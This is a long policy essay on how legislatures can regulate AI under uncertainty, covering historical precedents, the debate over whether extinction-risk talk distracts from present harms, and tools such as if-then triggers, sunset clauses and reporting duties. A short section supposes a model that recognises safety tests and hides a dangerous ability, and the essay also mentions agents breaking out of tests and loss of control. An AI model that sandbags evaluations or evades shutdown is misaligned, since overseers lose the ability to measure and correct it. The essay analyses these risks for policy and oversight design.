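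Whether lawmakers waited too long depends on how much harm social media platforms do, and researchers disagree. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that adolescents' use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, studied Facebook's college-by-college rollout in the United States between 2004 and 2006 and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does.

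The student surveys behind that result dated from the 2000s, but the study appeared about sixteen years after Facebook reached the last of those colleges. The evidence came slowly because nobody with access to the data had both the ability and the incentive to study it. Researchers might have settled much of this argument by 2010 if a government had required platforms to share data with them in 2006. State legislators moved faster on companion chatbots, passing the first laws about a year after the first widely reported lawsuit.

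Asbestos is a clearer case of delay. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) begins its account in 1898, when a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. A government study in 1930 found lung disease in two thirds of long-serving workers at one factory. Britain introduced dust rules the next year, but they covered only parts of the industry and inspectors enforced them poorly. Doctors linked asbestos to lung cancer and then to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

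The agency's report cites a Dutch estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, rather than in 1993, it would have avoided about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in cleanup and compensation. Mesothelioma often appears decades after exposure, so people continue to die of it long after a ban. Evidence about an AI product is unlikely to take that long, but in entry-level hiring, as with asbestos, a whole group of people has already been harmed by the time the harm is certain.

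### How many alarms were false?

The agency's second *Late Lessons* volume, published in 2013, addressed the obvious worry that governments acting on early warnings will regulate a great many imaginary dangers. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reported on 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They judged that only four were genuine, meaning that regulators had acted against a risk that turned out not to exist:

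- the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976
- the fear that a corn blight would return in 1971
- the cancer warnings about the sweetener saccharin
- the fear that irradiated food would harm consumers

In most of the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or governments had never regulated the supposed hazard. So the literature had greatly exaggerated the number of false alarms.

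Four out of 88 does not mean that a new warning has a 95% chance of being right, because Hansen and Tickner did not sample warnings at random. They collected cases that people had argued about in print, mostly about health and the environment. Unsettled cases are not confirmed dangers either. Hansen and Tickner also tested whether a risk existed, and a rule against a real but small risk can still do more harm than good. Reactors can melt down, but Winter and Bullock argue that overregulation of nuclear power was a mistake of this kind, which probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

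The four false alarms also did very different amounts of harm. Doctors vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine was linked to a few hundred cases of a paralyzing nerve disorder. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder tumors, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead, so saccharin stayed on sale. Scientists later showed that the tumors came from a process specific to rats, and Congress removed the label in 2000.

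### What the cases can show

People usually choose historical examples after they have reached a conclusion. Winter and Bullock treat the early internet as a success for restraint, but a parent who blames Instagram for a daughter's illness would call the same history a failure of restraint. Leicht compares premature AI law to the British guns at Singapore in 1942, which in the popular account pointed out to sea while the Japanese army came overland. Many of those guns could turn to face the land, but they had mostly shells for sinking ships. These details support better preparation at least as well as they support waiting.

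A law's successes are also harder to see than its failures. If the 1976 guidelines prevented an epidemic, nobody will ever know, while anyone can name the experiments they delayed. The benefits a law blocks are just as invisible, such as the apps that nobody launched after 2018. Critics and defenders of early law can therefore both correctly claim that the most important evidence is missing.

Given those limits, rules seem to have worked better when they were narrow and easy to amend, and when officials had good information or a way to get it. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It covered a short list of chemicals, scientists could measure the ozone directly, and member governments could vote to tighten the limits on listed chemicals without each having to ratify a new treaty. They first agreed to halve the use of the main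 chemicals, and within five years had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them almost entirely by 1996. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

| Rule | Scope | Who could change it | Information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Home Recording Act | One kind of device | Congress | A wrong guess about the next technology | Soon obsolete |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | One kind of experiment | A federal agency | Poor at first, then direct tests | Relaxed within a few years |
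| Montreal Protocol | A list of chemicals | Member governments, by vote | Direct measurements | Tightened repeatedly |
| Data protection regulation | Nearly all personal data | EU legislators | Two decades under an earlier law | Still in force, with fewer new apps |
| EU high-risk AI duties | Many uses in many industries | EU legislators | Standards unfinished | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Important decisions in several industries | State legislature | No earlier state law to learn from | Replaced before it started |

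The home-taping act shows that a narrow law can still fail. Congress defined it by a device, so it stopped mattering when people switched to other devices. The EU's ban on AI-made sexual images is also narrow, but it is more durable because it describes the harm and applies whatever software produces it. Compute thresholds are closer to the home-taping act because they define a law's scope by a feature of the technology.

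Six cases can't establish much, and the features in the table may not be what caused the outcomes. A simple problem is easier to cover with a narrow rule, to measure and to solve. Ozone loss had few causes, and a handful of companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes. No one-page list could cover everything that might make software discriminate against job applicants, so Colorado's legislators had a harder task.

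Past laws are least useful as a guide to superintelligence. Asbestos killed people, but once governments understood the danger they could still ban it, and everyone else could go on living. The historical record cannot include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to learn from it. Countries agreed the ozone treaty two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and they could tighten it later because the damage was building up over decades. If people lost control of an AI system, they might not have two years to respond.

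## Does attention to future risks come at the expense of present ones?

Legislators find it hard to ignore warnings of a disaster that would leave them no time to respond. Some critics think they should be warier of such warnings, because every hearing, grant and expert devoted to a hypothetical superintelligence could have been used to help people AI is already harming. Some campaigners who fear a catastrophe worry instead that rules on chatbots and deepfakes let politicians say they have dealt with AI.

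### The distraction argument

In May 2023, AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial published the following month in the journal *Nature*, which called such warnings "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, described the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI.

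The argument is most persuasive when applied to a legislature. Few legislative aides know enough about machine learning to draft a bill on it, and an aide who spends the spring on compute thresholds can't spend it on hiring software. Companies also have a reason to encourage work on future risks, because a rule that applies only to future models costs them nothing this year, while a rule on hiring software affects their customers immediately.

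*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The paper also objects that people in rich countries set the agenda. One of its authors describes their concern with extinction as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and the paper points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots.

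Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms and test each part. The argument requires talk of extinction to cause at least some of four things: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, companies steering public debate toward the future, and politicians writing laws about future AI. Those effects must then take something away from work on present harms.

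Their best point is that the success of ChatGPT explains the growth of investment in generative AI better than talk of extinction does. That investment grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Executives have also had great influence over tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played down the dangers.

Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on self-regulation. They expect alarm about extinction to strengthen the case for regulating now. But the executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 endorsed a mostly voluntary accord by the end of that month, roughly as the critics had predicted. The warnings didn't necessarily produce the accord, since such a rich industry might have secured a voluntary deal anyway. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

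Talk about future AI risks doesn't always suit AI companies. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, was among those who said current problems deserved full attention. Meta was publishing open-weight models at the time, and rules on dangerous future models probably threatened that strategy more than rules on deepfakes did.

### The opposite complaint

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) supports laws against catastrophic risk but advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. It acknowledges that this could backfire. Public anger might produce only age limits on chatbots or symbolic bans, which would calm voters without giving any official the power to inspect a frontier model. That anger might also help the industry dismiss concern about AI as a moral panic.

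Recent politics offers some support for this worry. Trump's executive order on state AI laws exempted child-safety laws but not frontier-model laws. New York's October law on children's chatbots came amid warnings about human extinction from AI, but the state had already enacted the RAISE Act, so the chatbot law did not replace a frontier law. A frontier bill that failed because legislators thought they had already done enough about AI would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have documented one.

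### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the most direct test of the distraction argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets of headlines would differ only in content.

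Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on each rating scale.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
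| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Only the 0.42 drop in May supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The June experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement, found no such drop. Its published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

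Reading five headlines once is a mild treatment compared with months of news coverage. The rating scales also can't measure a trade-off, because a participant can rate both present and future harms a nine, while a legislator with one free slot on the calendar has to choose between them.

Trippenbach and colleagues did force people to choose between warnings about AI, although they wanted to know which ones would make people act. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes. For each set, people picked the messages most and least likely to move them to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children, and extinction ranked last.

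Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could distort a theme's result. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled down the result for the mental-health theme. The result for extinction looks more reliable, since that theme ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups.

The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reached a similar result in a trial published in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, included petition-signing as an outcome so that the trial would measure more than stated intentions. Over a quarter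 of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The index compares topics with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. Jobs did worse here than in the American test, which had no environmental messages. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, which may help explain the middling score. Both teams wanted to help campaigners on AI risk, so they had little incentive to find that extinction was a weak message.

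These experiments make it unlikely that talk of extinction has displaced public concern about present harms. But the distraction argument is mainly about legislators, who may respond differently, and none of the experiments sampled them or measured how they spend committee time and money. In February 2026, Britain's largest AI protest so far drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. Later that year, more than 70 MPs and peers called for a ban on superintelligence.

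### Grants, summits and agencies

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a research survey published in September 2026, treats the Zurich result as evidence that attention to future risks does not distract individuals from present ones, but not as evidence that the same is true of institutions. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

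Swoboda and colleagues rely on a late-2023 review by Grunewald, who works in AI governance. He looked at institutions for signs that the surge of interest in extinction that spring had hurt people working on present harms. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November focused more on extinction, with three of its four roundtables on risk devoted to closely related subjects. The organizers argued that the other problems were better handled through existing national and international work.

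Funding for work on present risks showed no sign of falling. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from $114,000 to about $443,000. Grunewald also found that when Google searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 higher. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

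The search result holds only if nothing else was affecting both kinds of search, and in 2023 many other things were. Foundations also take months to approve grants, so some of that money may reflect decisions made before the surge. Even where a group's budget grew, it might have grown faster without competition. The check is now mostly of historical interest, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

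One newer example fits the distraction argument better. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore dropped bias, a well-documented harm, but kept several others. Fear of extinction is not the obvious explanation, because the government was also seeking AI investment and good relations with the new Trump administration.

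State legislation is evidence against such a trade-off. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier-model laws, have also passed laws on chatbots, AI in therapy or AI in the workplace, and frontier-model laws are a tiny share of what states pass. But all three legislatures meet for much of the year and have sizable staffs. Texas lawmakers normally meet for 140 days every two years, so a long fight over frontier models there could more easily crowd out other legislation.

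### Where the agendas compete

The most direct trade-off would be a deal in Congress in which frontier developers accepted federal duties and the states lost some of their powers. The June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed such a deal, but it would have suspended only certain state laws on AI development, so most state rules on employers and chatbots would probably have survived. A clause that displaced every state law on AI could remove a California warehouse worker's protection against dismissal by software, in return for safety reports from a handful of companies. Congress could also do the reverse, passing a popular child-safety law and overriding SB 53 in the same bill.

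Future and present risks also compete for enforcement staff's time. A lawyer in New York's new AI unit who spends a month on a developer's safety framework has one less month to spend on a landlord's tenant-screening software.

The two agendas can also call for different technical work. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudiced and abusive content from training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI might expect that to achieve nothing. A regulator with a small budget would have to choose between the two agendas.

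The European Union postponed its duties for hiring and credit software but not its rules for general-purpose models. Its stated reasons for the delay were administrative and had nothing to do with superintelligence, so the delay does not prove that attention to future risks came at the expense of present ones.

### Measures that serve both aims

Three American law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that lawmakers mostly don't have to choose between present and future risks. They think both kinds of harm require oversight at every stage, from design and training to changes after release. Their main example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal that a model gives toxic answers, provides dangerous information or is easy to manipulate. The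 professors add that amending a basic AI law when a new threat appears is easier than starting from scratch.

Several measures could work this way, though how much they do depends on the drafting.

| Measure | Present harm | Future harm | How a law could miss one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A chatbot encourages self-harm | Agents break out of a test | It defines "incident" too narrowly |
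| Whistleblower protection | An engineer finds that hiring software rejects women | An engineer finds that her company skipped a safety test | It protects reports of only one kind of danger |
| Testing before release | Abusive or biased answers | Help with weapons | It requires tests for only one |
| Liability | A driverless car injures someone | Criminals use a model to attack a hospital | Damages exceed what the company could pay |

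SB 53 leaves much of this overlap unused. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties or enormous damage, so a developer probably does not have to report a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to kill himself. Its whistleblower rules mainly protect employees who report catastrophic danger or violations of the act, so an engineer who found that a model treated job applicants unfairly would have to rely on other laws for protection. Legislators could fix both problems by widening the definition, without creating a new agency.

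Trippenbach and colleagues expect work on present harms to help governments deal with future ones. A campaign prompted by a teenager's suicide might win independent audits or mandatory testing, and officials could later use the same powers on more dangerous systems. The researchers describe this as a possibility that campaigners would have to work for, and most chatbot laws passed so far support their caution. Requiring a chatbot to identify itself as software doesn't teach anyone to test whether a model can help design a pathogen. California's mandatory child-safety audits come closer to building such skills, because they create demand for auditors who can examine a model's behavior.

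Tokson and colleagues also argue that people who care little about discrimination or privacy may support AI regulation because they fear a catastrophe, and that their support can help pass laws covering both present and future risks. The first Zurich experiment gives this slight support, since extinction headlines also raised people's estimates of AI's capacity for immediate harm. In June the effect was smaller and no longer significant. PauseAI, which fears extinction, tried a similar alliance when it organized the London march with Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Marchers worried about jobs, art and democracy could agree on slowing AI down, though agreeing on a bill is harder.

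The claim that policymakers needn't choose between present and future risks is strongest for harms that come from the model itself. Many harms at work come from how an employer decides to use it. A company that replaces 60 call handlers may be using a model that has passed every safety test, so more testing wouldn't help those workers. Severance pay or retraining would help them, but wouldn't prevent a loss of control over AI. Tokson and colleagues accept that particular uses of AI need their own rules, but they also count mass displacement of workers among the harms that justify oversight of models, and such oversight would do little about it.

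### Harms that add up

Some researchers deny that present harms and catastrophic risks are separate subjects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI could raise the risk of disasters that people already fear, even if nobody builds a superintelligence. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it alone, as smoking does with heart attacks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

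For example, suppose fake images and articles become so common that people stop believing official news, while shrinking payrolls leave the government with less money for public health. Neither problem would end civilization. But if a severe pandemic struck when the government was short of money and the public ignored its warnings, far more people could die than would have ten years earlier.

One respondent to Field's survey wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full report of the Delphi study, reports the three greatest concerns that experts each picked from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities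 and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth at 21.6%. No single concern dominated, since even the top one was picked only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected from random choice. The centralization of power and the loss of a shared sense of reality are mostly gradual harms, which fit neither the usual picture of an AI catastrophe nor a typical consumer complaint.

Accumulative risk is harder to test than either of the agendas it joins. Almost any harm weakens a society a little, so the sponsor of almost any bill could claim to be preventing extinction, and nobody can measure how much a law on deepfakes lowers the chance of collapse. The argument is more useful when a sponsor spells out the steps, as in the pandemic example, because a committee can then check whether trust in health officials is falling and whether AI is contributing.

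## How can a law be written when nobody knows which future will come?

A committee drafting an AI law can't know whether progress will slow down, whether AI will take over most office work without becoming superintelligent, or whether it will start improving itself faster than officials can follow. A law written for one of these futures could be useless or harmful in another. Legislators can restrict little and prepare to act, make society more resilient, or restrict dangerous AI work until someone shows it is safe.

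### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, call the first strategy "radical optionality". They make four assumptions:

- Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology with large military uses will sooner or later need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the expertise for that oversight.

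They therefore argue that governments should impose few restrictions now but spend heavily on gathering information and building the ability to act. They recommend reporting by developers to a federal office, independent audits, government testing of models, stronger security against theft of model weights and much better hiring. They want Congress to override state laws only after deciding what federal rule should replace them. The burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months.

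The "radical" part is the spending. Winter and Bullock think a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be worth buying, because the other 5% might help society manage the most important invention in history. That reasoning is a poor way to choose between projects, since it would justify almost any of them, but the basic measures are cheap enough not to need it. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (Watney), the head of public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving estimates that a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models, would cost about $84 million a year, or 25 cents per American. Skilled people are harder to get than money, since Meta has offered some AI researchers packages worth more than a billion dollars, according to Bullock (2026).

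Some people who expect superintelligence still oppose most regulation for now. Dean Ball, the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that superintelligence has an 80% to 90% chance of arriving within 20 years. He worries that early rules would lock in a response to the wrong problem, for instance by restricting open-weight models that might later stop a few companies from becoming too powerful. But he supported California's SB 53, and he favors measures that legislators are unlikely to regret whatever happens.

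### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite forecast but recommend some of the same measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and argue that governments should invest in resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. They sort resilience policies into four groups and call the first three "no regret" because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. Those three protect institutions such as the free press and fair labor markets, build expertise inside and outside government, and set up specific defenses such as early-warning systems and incident reports.

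The fourth group includes open-weight releases, competition between developers, and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

Their main argument against restricting access to powerful models is that it creates a single point of failure. If a government defends against AI-assisted attacks by keeping the best models in a few hands, one theft or a cheaper training method defeats that defense. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, or paying experts to find security holes in hospital software, helps against attackers whether or not they use AI.

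The two returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and so harder to justify, the more it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't causing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Their example is American policy on encryption software. The government controlled exports, proposed a secret way in for investigators and criminally investigated a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

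Resilience is a good strategy for attacks that a society can survive, but it helps little against a system that nobody can switch off. It also requires more of government than a ban does, since many agencies have to legislate, spend and cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this is partly why governments have neglected it. But the case for better defenses doesn't depend on their forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the forecast but accepts that their policies may be right because attackers' abilities will grow quickly.

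### Precaution with an exit

A legislature that fears irreversible harm can restrict dangerous work now and relax the rules as evidence of safety arrives. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA worked this way, and the approval stage in the Sanders bill would do the same for advanced systems short of superintelligence. Winter and Bullock object that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that the delay might keep AI from preventing a war or a pandemic.

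Legislators need to draft the conditions for ending a restriction as carefully as the restriction itself. They have to specify what counts as evidence of safety, who judges it, and what happens if the judges never decide. If the restriction continues by default, officials who fear blame have little reason to lift it, but if it lapses by default, companies can wait for it to expire.

A licensing office that can't assess a safety claim will tend to approve everything or refuse everything. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), Winter and Bullock warn that Europe's precautionary approach could produce rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce. Supporters of precaution therefore have as much reason as Winter and Bullock to want expert officials in place first.

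| Strategy | It works best if | It goes wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Radical optionality | Warnings come early enough to act on | Legislators ignore the warnings |
| Resilience | Society can absorb the damage and recover | One failure is beyond recovery |
| Precaution with an exit | Officials can judge safety, and rivals comply | Nobody can show safety, or the danger was small |

Supporters of all three can agree on incident reports, whistleblower protection and expert staff, so a legislature can pass those without settling the argument. They disagree about restrictions, and most of the tools below let a legislature decide on a restriction now but apply it only if it becomes necessary.

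### Triggers

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, gives a detailed example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both must not deploy or keep the model.

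People who disagree about when such a model will exist can still agree on this rule. Someone who thinks the danger is imminent expects the rule to require safeguards soon, while a skeptic expects it to require little more than testing. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six capabilities that might deserve such rules.

The difficulty is measurement. The ideal test would compare how well novices in a laboratory could make the weapon with and without the model, but nobody can run it safely. Researchers can substitute a harmless microbe that is equally hard to handle, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most testers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers badly probably can't help a terrorist, but testers learn much less from good answers, because passing an exam is easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory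 work. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the duties begin when tests show a model is getting close to being able to help.

Anthropic tried this for more than two years. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A laboratory trial it supported also had ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

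Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies and governments to act. It then replaced some of its commitments with public goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the change as "basically giving up on hard commitments" (Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). By July the company was on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A legislature can't revise a statute that often, which would make a statutory trigger more credible than a company's but harder to fix.

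Economic triggers have a longer record. Under a 1970 federal law, American states must offer extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the share of insured workers claiming them reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The law's main advantage is that it needs no vote in a recession. But after 2009 unemployment stayed high so long that it was no longer 20% above its recent level, and states faced losing the extra weeks while millions were still out of work. Congress had to let states compare their current rates with those of an earlier year.

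### Who does the measuring

AI developers have the best data and a motive to read it favorably. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI-run research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

METR then spent months inside Anthropic, drawing on unreleased models' scores and about 15 interviews. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

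Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government office that can handle secrets. A statute could give CAISI the right to read the full report.

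The choice of measure also affects when a law takes effect. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work and takes some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A duty that began when AI did half the research would already apply if the law counted any participation, but not if it counted only work that AI leads. Easy measures can also mislead. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

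### When a model recognizes the test

A trigger based on test results could stay off if the model recognizes the test and hides what it can do. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and their test would catch it nine times in ten. A clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. But if the model hides the ability half the time, the test catches it only 45% of the time, and a clean result leaves a 12% chance.

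A legislature can allow for this by requiring the developer to rule the ability out, so that the duty also applies when test results are inconclusive. Testers can also train a copy of the model to show its full ability, disguise tests as ordinary user requests, and count incidents after release as evidence. These methods work better for finding out what a model can do than for predicting how it will behave, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test is hard to distinguish from one that always behaves well.

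### Adjustable thresholds, sunsets and reviews

Compute thresholds go out of date, so legislators can let an agency change them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have done so, but only a new law could have changed its $100 million cost threshold. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of another whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. In the EU, the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. It has less freedom to change the Act's focus on individual models, and companies often can't tell whether modifying a model makes it a new one with a full set of duties. Ball would avoid that problem by regulating companies instead of models.

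An agency that can tighten a threshold can also loosen it until the law covers nobody. American agencies have also become more exposed to the president's wishes. A reader commenting on Bullock notes that the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Legislators could limit how far an agency can loosen a threshold by setting a maximum in the law.

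A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Patriot Act of 2001 had one for 16 of its surveillance powers, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will reconsider the law. A useful law can also expire by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 during a fight over the federal budget.

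A mandatory review avoids that danger because the law continues unless someone changes it, but legislators can ignore the findings, as they can with SB 53's annual review. Congress avoided this problem when closing military bases. From 1990, independent commissions drew up lists of closures, which took effect once the president approved them unless Congress rejected the whole list. A review of AI thresholds could work the same way.

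### Reporting duties and sandboxes

Reporting is the easiest duty to enact, but a developer can comply without saying anything useful. The former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, complains that SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety policy "even if it's garbage", and that New York will merely require more detail. He also complains that nobody outside a company checks whether it follows its policy. The Illinois audits will address this, but only from 2028. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by requiring a separate report on how each model meets the company's safety framework. These reports also need readers, and Winter and Bullock think state governments mostly can't handle sensitive ones securely, so they would send those to a federal office.

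A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision with some rules suspended. Utah set one up in 2024 and made its first agreement with ElizaChat, a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. Texas allows tests of up to three years. These small trials make it easier for officials to learn early, but companies that volunteer for supervision are probably more careful than the rest. A trial with a few hundred users will also miss harms that affect one user in a million. Suspending rules would be the wrong way to test a system that might escape control.

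### Dormant powers

Some powers are meant to be used only in an emergency, such as the power to halt AI development that the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave such powers out of their plan. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appears to have used powers intended for foreign adversaries against an American company, to punish it for its position in a contract negotiation. But in a real emergency, a government might need such powers to quickly cut a company out of military supply chains or make it change a model.

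In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark doubts that their milder measures are safe from abuse either, because a determined government can stretch an authority well beyond what its drafters intended. The history of emergency law supports him. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by a vote that the president couldn't veto. The Supreme Court ruled against such votes in 1983, so Congress had to switch to a procedure that the president could veto. When Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, he vetoed both resolutions.

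An emergency power is therefore safer if each use expires unless Congress votes to continue it, because the president then needs Congress's support rather than just a third of one chamber. Winter and Bullock would also bar officials from using any AI system that fails tests of whether it refuses illegal orders.

### A draft law

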